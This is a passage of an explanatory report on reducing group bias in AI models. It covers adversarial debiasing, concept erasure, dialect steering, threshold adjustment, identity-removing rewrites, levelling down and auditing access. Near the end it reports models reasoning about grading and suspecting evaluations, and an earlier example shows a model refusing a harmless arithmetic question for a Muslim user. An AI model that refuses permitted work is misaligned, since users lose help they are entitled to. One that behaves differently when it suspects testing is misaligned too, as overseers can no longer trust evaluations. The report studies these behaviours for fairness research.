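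A guarantee about how well an assistant satisfies its users on average doesn't extend to any particular group of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for mathematical guarantees that hold for many overlapping groups at once, without steeply increasing the data and computation required. Someone still has to specify the groups beforehand.

Sorting raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, can reveal groups that nobody listed, but only if those groups prefer different answers. Speakers of a dialect may want the same answers as everyone else and still get worse ones because the assistant misreads their questions. Their choices would look like everyone else's, so the method would not identify them as a group.

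## Adversarial training and removing group information from the model

Re-weighting changes how much each group counts in training, but the finished model can still infer a user's group and react to it. Another approach removes the group information from the model. Researchers have mostly developed these methods for systems that sort people or texts into categories. They are harder to apply to an assistant, which needs some of the information they remove.

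### A predictor against an adversary

In adversarial debiasing, as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, describe it, two models train together. The predictor does the task, such as estimating whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The adversary tries to guess the person's group from the predictor's output. Training repeats four steps:

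1. The predictor makes predictions for some examples.
2. The adversary guesses each person's group from those predictions.
3. An update to the adversary makes its guesses better.
4. An update to the predictor makes its predictions better and the adversary's guesses worse.

An adversary that receives only the predictions pushes the predictor toward demographic parity. If it also receives the correct answers, it pushes the predictor toward equalised odds.

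The fourth step uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. With L_P as the predictor's loss and L_A as the adversary's, the predictor's parameters move against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The first term improves performance on the task. The second removes the part of that improvement that would also help the adversary. The third raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

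Suppose the predictor has two parameters, ∇L_P is (1, 2) and ∇L_A is (1, 0). Moving against (1, 2) would lower both the predictor's loss and the adversary's. Subtracting the projection, (1, 0), leaves (0, 2), and moving against that lowers the predictor's loss without lowering the adversary's. With α = 0.5, the full expression is (−0.5, 2), and moving against it still lowers the predictor's loss but raises the adversary's. Without the projection term, the result would be (0.5, 2), and the adversary's loss would still fall.

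Zhang and colleagues tested the method on American census data, aiming for equalised odds between women and men. The last row of this table is calculated from their counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Others wrongly rated as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| All predictions correct | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

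Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and both gaps in error rates nearly disappeared. But much of this narrowing came from levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. The model missed more high-earning men than before and almost as many high-earning women.

Training is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues call it "often touchy" and report that the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. They had to increase α steadily during training while shrinking each update. Their proof that the method reaches the chosen fairness criterion assumes that training converges and that the losses have a simple shape, which they acknowledge is untrue of most neural networks.

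### What the adversary misses

An adversary can also take as input the predictor's internal state, the list of numbers that represents a text inside the model. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with small models that classified tweets, for example by whether they were positive or negative, or whether they mentioned another user. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

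The researchers then froze the model and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the group from the model's internal state. The race labels came from the tweets' vocabulary and location, so they mainly reflect dialect.

| Task and group | Group guessed, ordinary training | Group guessed, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
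|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race but little about gender or age. In the sentiment model, the adversary scored 49.0%, while a new classifier trained after the model had stopped changing scored 56.0%. On tweets that neither had seen in training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. The adversary probably scored lower because the model kept changing while it learned, leaving it always slightly out of date.

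Larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and a heavier penalty all reduced the leakage, but none removed it. When the penalty was too heavy, the model could no longer learn its task. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept an adversary's failure to predict the group as proof that the group information is gone, and should train new classifiers on the finished model to check for it.

### Erasing a direction

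Linear erasure removes group information without adversarial training, by editing a finished model's internal state. Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers. Two requests from group A are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two from group B are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear classifier, which separates points with a straight line, can tell the groups apart by the first number. Setting that number to zero moves the points to (0, 3), (0, −3), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both groups now have the same average, (0, 0).

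Real models use thousands of numbers, and several directions may reveal the group. Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, removes them one after another:

1. Train a linear classifier to guess the group.
2. Remove the direction it relies on, by projecting every point onto the classifier's null space, where its output carries no information.
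3. Train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

*LEACE* (2023) needs only one step. With d as the difference between two groups' average points, μ as the overall average and Σ as the covariance matrix (which records how the numbers vary together), its formula for two groups reduces to

new x = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

LEACE moves every point parallel to the line between the two groups' averages until the averages coincide. Of all linear edits that make the averages coincide, it changes the points least on average. To erase part-of-speech information from an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single well-chosen projection could match 35 rounds of null-space projection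 and disturb the remaining information less.

LEACE comes with a proof that, if the groups have equal averages, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that always gives the same prediction. This holds for all the usual (convex) losses, but only on the data used to fit the edit.

Other information about the group remains. In the example, the second number is more than 2 away from zero for group A and less than 2 away for group B, so a rule based on that distance still identifies the group for every request. Even a linear cut-off at 2 gets three of the four right, because the proof covers loss, not accuracy. Group information also remained in real word vectors after 35 rounds of null-space projection. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

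*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering group information by using neural networks to find what to remove. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every possible non-linear classifier without damaging other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that classifiers rely partly on features other than the one they are trained to detect, even in a set-up designed to prevent this, so removing what a classifier uses can also remove useful information.

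### When group and task go together

Erasing group information doesn't guarantee fair results. The LEACE paper removed gender from a model's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession from the edited representations. It measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified the profession for one gender than for the other.

| | Profession correct | Gender gap |
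|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining the classifier on the edited representations brought back most of the gap. One probable reason is that the averages match over the whole dataset but not within each profession. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, a classifier may be unable to recover gender across the whole dataset but still able to recover it among nurses.

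He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the group and the task are statistically associated, an edit that hides the group across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear information about the task or leave the group detectable among examples with the same task label. Their proof covers tasks and groups with two categories each. In their tests on photographs, group information remained among examples with the same task label after LEACE in all four image models.

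Their alternative equalises the groups' averages within each task label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. But it requires a task label for every example used to fit the edit, and an assistant's requests don't divide neatly into two categories. If most visa questions come from people who write in their second language, erasing every trace of their first language could also remove clues that a question is about visas.

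### Information an assistant needs

An adversary given an assistant's answers can predict the user's language from the language of the reply. The assistant could prevent this by answering everyone in English, but those answers would be useless to many of the people the developer wanted to help. Erasing language information from the assistant's internal state would cause a similar problem before it replies, because it needs that information to interpret a question in Spanish.

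Dialect also carries meaning. In African American English, "she be working" means she works regularly, while "she working" usually means she is working now. A model that can't distinguish the dialect from standard English may miss that difference. The LEACE paper showed how much language models depend on grammar by erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of seven models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The paper did not test dialect, but dialect also shows in grammar.

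Writing style may be just as hard to remove. Van Koevering and Field trained probes to recognise a "women's" or "men's" style in the small Llama model. The probes reached 96.2% accuracy after the first layer and stayed above 96% through the last. Replacing one layer's activity with activity from the other version of the request changed the model's next-word predictions most in the early layers. But replacing activity that early is nearly the same as swapping the requests, so a large effect there is unsurprising.

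Van Koevering and Field also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. Steering moderately toward the women's style produced hesitant text full of hedges. Steering equally hard the other way produced formatting errors and stray place names, and steering harder in either direction produced repeated words. They conclude that the style is entangled with features the model needs for coherent writing.

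That may be right, but they tested only four non-zero strengths, on one layer of one small model. The weakest multiplied a direction of length 1 by 15, while the steering study described next used a total strength of at most 1, spread over four layers. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the scale of internal activity differs between models, but a lower strength might have kept the text coherent.

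### Steering toward African American English

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for suitably standardised data, using steering to delete a concept is a special case of the erasure method LEACE. A developer can instead add the concept's direction so that the model follows the user's dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, uses 17,479 real tweets and their standard English translations. It found that six open models from 2024 or 2025, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, lean toward standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English.

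The researchers steered each model as follows:

1. They ran the model on the openings of 7,000 tweets in both versions and recorded the activity of each layer at the last token.
2. For each layer, they subtracted the standard English activity from the dialect activity, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a dialect direction, v.
3. Using 1,200 other tweets, they added noise to the dialect words and restored the original activity in one layer at a time. They kept the four layers whose restoration did most to revive the preference for dialect continuations.
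4. While the model was running, they changed the activity h in each of those layers to h + βwv. Here w is the layer's share of the steering, and β is the overall strength, which they chose for each model using 1,000 further pairs.

The first test used 2,000 new pairs to measure how often a model chose the dialect continuation after an opening in the dialect. The alternatives were putting four worked examples in the prompt, context-aware decoding (which gives the preceding text more influence) and LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute).

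| Model | Unchanged | Examples in prompt | Context-aware decoding | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 39.4% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 46.2% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
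| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering beat fine-tuning by 8 to 15 percentage points. The next table shows other results before and after steering. "Same sentiment" is how often the model gave both versions of a tweet the same label (positive, negative or neutral). The preference score compares how strongly a model favours the matching continuation after standard English and after the dialect, and is zero if the preference is equally strong after both. Lower perplexity is better.

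| Model | Same sentiment | Preference for standard English | Perplexity, dialect | Perplexity, standard English | Standard continuation after standard opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 86% | 60.6 → 48.2 | 123.9 → 107.4 | 26.7 → 27.9 | 89.1% → 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 73% → 77% | 70.8 → 60.3 | 85.8 → 82.8 | 20.6 → 24.6 | 79.7% → 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79% → 86% | 57.3 → 49.7 | 82.8 → 77.3 | 23.3 → 23.9 | 88.6% → 88.4% |
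| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 55% → 63% | 68.9 → 60.8 | 142.8 → 133.0 | 28.1 → 28.3 | 75.5% → 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 80% → 85% | 89.3 → 82.9 | 133.4 → 121.9 | 56.3 → 56.6 | 82.9% → 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% → 65% | 34.9 → 27.6 | 67.7 → 64.1 | 15.5 → 15.7 | 88.6% → 87.7% |

Steering raised perplexity in standard English by less than 5% for five models, but by 19% for Phi-3. Stronger steering did more damage. At β = 1, Phi-4's perplexity in standard English rose from 26.5 to 45.2 on the pairs used for tuning, and the model chose the standard continuation after a standard opening only 68% of the time. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points, but those tests were too small to detect a slight decline.

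The gains in the first of these tables are less certain than they look. In the study's initial audit, Gemma 3 without steering chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time, more often than the steered version did later. The researchers attribute such differences to separate samples of tweets, but sampling error is only about 2 points. The results also depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. Moving the cut to the middle raised Phi-4's rate from 40.1% to 60.1% without steering. The researchers tested all the methods on the same questions, so the comparison between them still holds, but the preference score is a better guide to the size of the effect. It fell by 7% to 21%, so most of the preference for standard English remained.

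Three native speakers also compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which came from the steered model. In 73.0% of judgements, the steered text matched the dialect better, and in 9.8% the unsteered text did. The speakers flagged the dialect as exaggerated in 5.1% of steered texts and 35.2% of unsteered ones. They belonged to the research team, so ratings from outsiders would be stronger evidence.

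This method uses information about the user's dialect to match that dialect, whereas erasure would remove the information. Users may not always want a match. The paper cites research in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful but wanted to choose when a model used it. A product could offer steering as a setting, which would give users that choice and avoid guessing who speaks the dialect. As with other translated tweets, the original and the translation may differ in informality as well as dialect.

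The study also didn't test whether dialect speakers got more accurate or complete answers. A steered shopping assistant might sound more like the customer but still misinterpret a question about washing a jacket.

### Separating information instead of deleting it

Shamsaie and Modarressi, who audited two voice assistants, also tried a fix on open speech encoders, the models that turn sound into numbers for other software to use. They added a small network that keeps information about the words, the voice and the speaking style in separate directions. This is meant to let later components use the words without the voice information, while keeping that information available when needed.

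In one encoder, the overlap between voice and meaning fell by 72%. In a test on real accented speech, the word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served one, so the gap narrowed while recognition improved for both. Part of the improvement came from giving all the voices equal weight in training, since the gaps shrank much less without equal weighting.

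Evidence on current assistants is limited. The 2026 experiments described here altered open language models, image representations and speech encoders, but not a leading commercial assistant. Outside researchers can't run such tests on ChatGPT or Claude because the methods require access to the model's internal activity, but the developers could run them and publish the results.

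## Correcting answers after training

A company that rents a model through an API can't retrain it or edit its internal activity, but it can change the request before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. The oldest corrections of this kind, known as post-processing, were designed for yes-or-no decisions.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone whose credit score is above a threshold, and good borrowers in one group tend to have lower scores than those in another. Hardt and colleagues leave the scoring model unchanged and satisfy equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold, chosen so that the same share of good borrowers in each group gets a loan.

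Equalised odds also requires the same share of bad borrowers in each group to get a loan, and one threshold per group usually can't equalise the shares for both good and bad borrowers. The solution is to give each group two thresholds. Applicants above the higher one always get a loan, those below the lower one never do, and a weighted coin toss decides the rest.

In a case study of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, a single threshold for all races gave the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. But Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian ones. Equal opportunity gave 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds reduces profit because the lender has to judge every group as inaccurately as the one that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives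 the lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

The same thing can happen with an assistant's refusals. In an invented example, a safety filter blocks 90% of harmful requests from each group, but it also blocks 5% of harmless requests from group A and 15% from group B. If the developer has only the filter's verdicts to work with, the best way to satisfy equalised odds is to treat group A worse. The assistant refuses a random 10.6% of the group A requests that the filter let through, and answers a random 1.2% of those it blocked:

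harmless requests refused: 0.05 × 0.988 + 0.95 × 0.106 ≈ 0.15

harmful requests refused: 0.90 × 0.988 + 0.10 × 0.106 ≈ 0.90

Both groups now have the same refusal rates, but nobody in group B gets a better answer than before.

Random decisions are also hard to defend to the people affected. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) explains that the method reverses decisions for people chosen at random. Two people in group A could therefore send the same harmless question and only one would get an answer. An alternative, reject-option classification, changes only uncertain decisions near the threshold. In those cases, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome and everyone in the other group gets the unfavourable one.

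These methods require knowing which group each person belongs to. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the method of Hardt and colleagues assumes this information is correct for everyone. An assistant often has to guess the group. When Llama 3.3 guessed users' gender from their chat histories, it was correct for only half of the women.

Threshold changes and similar adjustments work only where the assistant's behaviour depends on a score, as with refusals, stated confidence and rankings. Most of what an assistant writes doesn't, so if Ashley gets a dull bedtime story, the developer can't improve it by lowering a threshold. If an assistant claims 90% confidence in its Swahili answers but is right only 75% of the time, the developer can make it state 75%. This tells Swahili speakers how far to trust the answers but doesn't make the answers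 more accurate. In a ranking, such as a shopping assistant's list of products, the developer can adjust the scores that determine the order.

### Choosing among several answers

For free text, a developer can have the assistant write several answers and let a grader model pick one. Suppose single answers are correct 90% of the time for group A and 80% for group B, and errors are independent. With two answers per request, both are correct 81% of the time for group A and 64% for group B, and exactly one is correct 18% and 32% of the time. If the grader picks the correct one in 80% of those mixed pairs for group A but only 55% for group B, accuracy becomes

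group A: 81 + 0.80 × 18 = 95.4%

group B: 64 + 0.55 × 32 = 81.6%

Both groups get better answers, but the gap widens from 10 points to 13.8. If the grader were equally accurate for both groups, the gap would narrow to 5.8 points. Since graders can be less accurate in some dialects and languages, a developer needs to test the grader on each group before using it. Real errors are also rarely independent. An assistant that misreads a question once will often misread it again, which leaves the grader no good answer to pick.

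### Telling the model to ignore identity

In an example from Vijjini and colleagues, a model told that its user was Muslim refused to solve an arithmetic problem about renovating and reselling a house, with the explanation that the question "promotes illegal activities such as flipping a house". The easiest remedy for such behaviour is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.

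Vijjini and colleagues tested four instructions meant to reduce personalization bias, the spread of scores across stated identities, in Llama 3.1 8B. The instructions lowered it from 3.53 to between 1.84 and 2.09. The most effective one said that the model's reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity. But the instructions often made answers less accurate overall, so some of the improvement may come from lower scores for the identities that had scored highest.

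The effect also varies between models. Zhang and colleagues put 18 stated identities before test questions and gave three models a similar instruction. On a hard knowledge test, the instruction cut gpt-oss-20B's bias from 4.48 to 0.61 but slightly raised Llama 3.3's. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, the instruction raised average bias by 32%, mostly because of gpt-oss-20B. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several published debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models. One prompt made Llama 3 70B rewrite every sentence instead of answering the question.

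An instruction can also narrow the gap between groups while distorting the answers. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about other people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that varied race and gender, and a "blind" version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers to the eight versions and its answer to the blind one, measured in the log-odds of "yes".

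| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from the blind answers, often by making "yes" more likely overall. An audit that measured only those differences would have missed this.

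Overcorrection is another risk. Christian and Mazor also gave the models both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning. Both models tended to favour the side the user claimed as their own. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other side.

Instructions may be no more reliable at preventing bias based on writing style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told two models that were grading work not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. Both still gave significantly biased grades.

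### Translating the request into a standard variety

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and converted them into other varieties of English. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English. A developer might avoid such losses by translating requests into standard English before the model answers them.

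Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested this on search systems, which many assistants use to find material for their answers. They took 647 health questions that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, and had six systems look for the doctor's original reply to each among 112,165 replies. A system scored 1 for ranking the right reply first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. GPT-5 mini then translated the questions into mainstream English, and the systems searched again. The first column of figures shows how much higher the systems scored on a separate set of mainstream English questions.

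| Search system | Gap before translation | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| BM25 (matches exact words) | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| BGE-large | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.032 |

Translation helped three of the six systems and made no significant difference to the others. It didn't close any of the five significant gaps.

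Dialect may not explain all of the remaining difference, because the mainstream questions came from different patients, who may have asked about things that were easier to find. The classifier was also unreliable. It labelled entries such as "zzxczxc" and "bhjkhjkhklhk" as dialect, and the researchers removed them.

Tang and colleagues warn that translation may add or drop medical content. Translating "my chest be hurting" as "my chest is hurting" replaces a recurring symptom with a current one, which could change the advice.

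### Rewriting the request without irrelevant identity cues

When a user states an identity openly, a developer can remove it without changing the rest of the request. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a stated identity changes a model's internal representation of what is true or only its answers. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3's accuracy differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. They then trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probes were right 86% to 87% of the time whichever identity the user stated.

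They concluded that the model's factual knowledge stays stable and that identity affects how it chooses an answer. That is plausible, but the probe results are averages over ten parts of the model, which would hide some differences. The probes also show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it answers.

Their method has three stages:

1. A program finds explicit identity terms in the request, such as "senior citizen". For each one, a language model judges whether removing it would change the information needed to answer.
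2. Another model removes the irrelevant terms or replaces them with a neutral word such as "individual". The assistant answers the rewritten request.
3. As an option, the assistant adapts the style of that answer to the user without changing its content. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

For example, if a user mentions being in high school and then asks what sign marks the covenant for Jewish males, the method removes the mention of school but keeps the word "Jewish", because the question is about Jewish practice.

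The researchers tested the first two stages on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B. The 18 identities covered education, religion, race, career, age and gender. The table gives personalization bias in points, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | No correction | Instruction | Rewriting | Reduction from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 77% |
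| MMLU-Pro (hard general knowledge) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 89% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 73% |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 57% |

Unlike the instruction, rewriting reduced bias for every model on every benchmark. But the 89% reduction on MMLU-Pro depends heavily on gpt-oss-20B, which had by far the most bias. For the other two models together, the reduction was about 59%.

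Rewriting closed the gaps without making answers worse, at least for Llama 3.3. On all four benchmarks, its scores after rewriting were within 0.3 points of its scores when the user stated no identity. Rewriting also reduced the effect of three phrases from real chats ("I am interning at a company", "I was born in 1985" and "As a father") on Llama's accuracy to less than 0.2 points each.

People who checked 500 of the rewritten requests agreed with 98.8% of them. One faulty rewrite removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Another kept "I am a full-time worker" before a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to, probably because both concern work. The agreement rate may be lower in real use, because the researchers had attached identities to general questions, where removing them was nearly always right. Real users who mention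 their age or religion are more likely to have a reason for doing so.

Rewriting also takes time and money because one reply can require several model calls. A developer can reduce both by running the later steps only when the first detects an identity term.

Christian and Mazor tested a similar idea by letting a model send a redacted version of the request to a fresh copy of itself, which then answered without information about the person's race or gender. When the researchers did the redaction, the models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. When the models could choose whether to consult the copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases. They also redacted badly. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its redacted requests, depending on the instruction, and Qwen2.5 in 65% to 78%.

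These methods can't remove a signal that runs through the whole request. Zhang and colleagues deal only with explicit identity terms and leave writing style and earlier conversations to future research. *Beyond PII* (2025) studied how people try to hide personal details from a language model. Most paraphrased their text, which worked poorly. Leaving details out or making them vaguer worked better. A dialect speaker can't leave out the dialect without in effect translating every sentence. Similarly, a developer can't easily hide what a model could infer from a year of questions about Linux without deleting context that the next answer may need.

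### Levelling down

Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly for group A and 80% for group B, and the groups are the same size. A developer is choosing between two corrections:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 85% |
| First correction | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| Second correction | 89% | 85% | 4 points | 87% |

The first correction removes the gap without improving anyone's answers. The second leaves a 4-point gap, but group B gets a quarter fewer wrong answers.

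Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many standard fairness methods level down, meaning that they impose losses on the better-served group that do not help the other group. Group A's one-point loss in the second correction would not count as leveling down if group B's gain depended on it.

Their main example is an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first has it label more Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by labelling some white patients whose risk is uncertain as low-risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

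Methods that aim for equal rates while losing as little accuracy as possible tend to lower results for the better-served group as well as raise them for the other, because changing uncertain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, it narrowed gaps partly by lowering results for the better-served group. Readers can't see this loss if a developer reports only the gap.

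Strict egalitarians would still see some good in the first correction, because they value equality in itself. Lowering the better-off group can also bring indirect benefits. For example, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to everyone. And where people compete for something scarce, such as college places, one group may have to lose an unfair advantage before the other can have a fair chance.

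Opponents argue that a change can't be an improvement if it makes nobody better off. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black residents gained no pool, and the closure expressed contempt for them. Other views of justice avoid this result by giving priority to the worst-off or by requiring a decent minimum for everyone.

For most uses of an assistant, the case for improving answers for the worst-served group is stronger. A correct answer about medicine for one user takes nothing away from another, so making it worse would not help anyone else. Cover letters are a partial exception because applicants compete for the same jobs, so a better letter for one can hurt another's chances.

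Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach, instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum of 85%, only the second correction in the table would pass. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a low minimum could leave a large gap between groups.

### Neutral answers and useful personalisation

Removing a user's identity from a request can make answers more equal but worse. Vijjini and colleagues found that stating any identity made GPT-3.5 less accurate and GPT-4o more accurate, so removing it from requests to GPT-4o might have made the answers more equal and slightly worse. Removing the user's age would also remove the extra caution that several models showed towards minors.

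Zhang and colleagues try to keep some of the benefit by letting identity affect style but not content. They tested this by adapting answers for a high school student and for someone with a PhD. When they only told the model to adapt its style, the reading levels differed more, but bias rose on two of the three benchmarks. Their method also adapted the reading level but kept bias low.

This division works well when the correct content is the same for everyone, but it is less clear how to handle a question such as "I'm 70. How should I start running?" Advice that ignores age might leave out a useful precaution, while advice based on age might patronise someone who has been fit all their life. Age can be more or less relevant here, but the rewriting method has to either keep it or remove it.

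One possible rule is to use what people say about themselves in the request and ignore what the system has inferred from their name or dialect. Users then decide when their identity should affect the answer. But OpenAI departs from this rule to protect users it predicts are under 18.

Privacy research suggests another compromise, keeping the practical need and dropping the personal trait behind it. In an example from *InferPriv* (2026), an AI agent asks whether a hotel room has a refrigerator without mentioning that the guest needs it for medication. A developer could rewrite requests to an assistant in the same way. "I'm blind. Compare these two phones" could become "Compare these two phones in a format that works with a screen reader." The rewritten request still hints at the user's disability, and the answer might leave out which phone has better accessibility features, which a blind user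 may want to know.

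## Who can run an audit and what developers disclose

Anyone with an account can test a finished assistant, but what an auditor can learn depends largely on how much they can see of the system and its users.

### What each auditor can see

An outsider can run most of a counterfactual audit by typing prompts. Harvey and colleagues designed their method, which they used on Rufus, to work with prompts alone because external auditors often get no deeper access. Some failures can be found with a single question. New York City's chatbot for businesses told owners that they could take a cut of their employees' tips, which is illegal. Finding a disparity requires the same access but more work, because the auditor has to send matched questions for each group.

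Outsiders can't see who uses the product, what those people ask or what its memory holds about them. Researchers with donated or public chats can see some of this. Donors can also report their gender or education in a survey, as volunteers from four countries did for Zaman and Garimella. Researchers who use public collections such as WildChat don't have to recruit donors, but they still have to work out who wrote each chat. These collections can also expose people. Raman and colleagues cite research that found identifying details, sexual preferences and drug habits in released chats, which the users may not have meant to make public.

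The developer has the real traffic, the memory, the training data and the model. This table compares the three positions at each stage of an audit.

| Stage | Outsider with an account | Researcher with donated or public chats | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the groups | From what is publicly known about users | From the people in the collection | From actual use |
| Signal or identify them | Adds a name, identity or dialect | Asks donors or infers from the text | Any of these, plus account records |
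| Collect answers | New answers to the auditor's prompts | Past answers to real requests | Both, in large numbers |
| Grade and compare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace the cause | By guesswork or with a copy | From patterns in the chats | By experiments on each component |
| Correct the problem | No | No | Yes |
| Measure again | Yes, after release | Only with newer chats | Yes, before and after release |

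OpenAI already has a method that could support a large fairness audit. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. It then used automatic labels to count violations of its content rules. The company predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Because the earlier turns come from real conversations, the method can reveal failures that auditors miss when they replay only a user's first message.

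OpenAI published these forecasts by type of violation, not by user group. If one group received harassing answers at the predicted rate and another at twice that rate, an auditor would need about 270,000 turns from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could collect that many, but few outside researchers could.

Even OpenAI's sample includes only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excludes conversations that involve more than text. If people in some groups opt out more often, the sample will underrepresent them.

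Real traffic also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about how it would be graded during these simulations, but did so much more in some artificial tests. This advantage may not last, because in a later simulation of coding work, OpenAI found signs that GPT-6 Astra suspected an evaluation in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. The rate may be lower in simulations of ordinary chats, which don't have to imitate the user's software.

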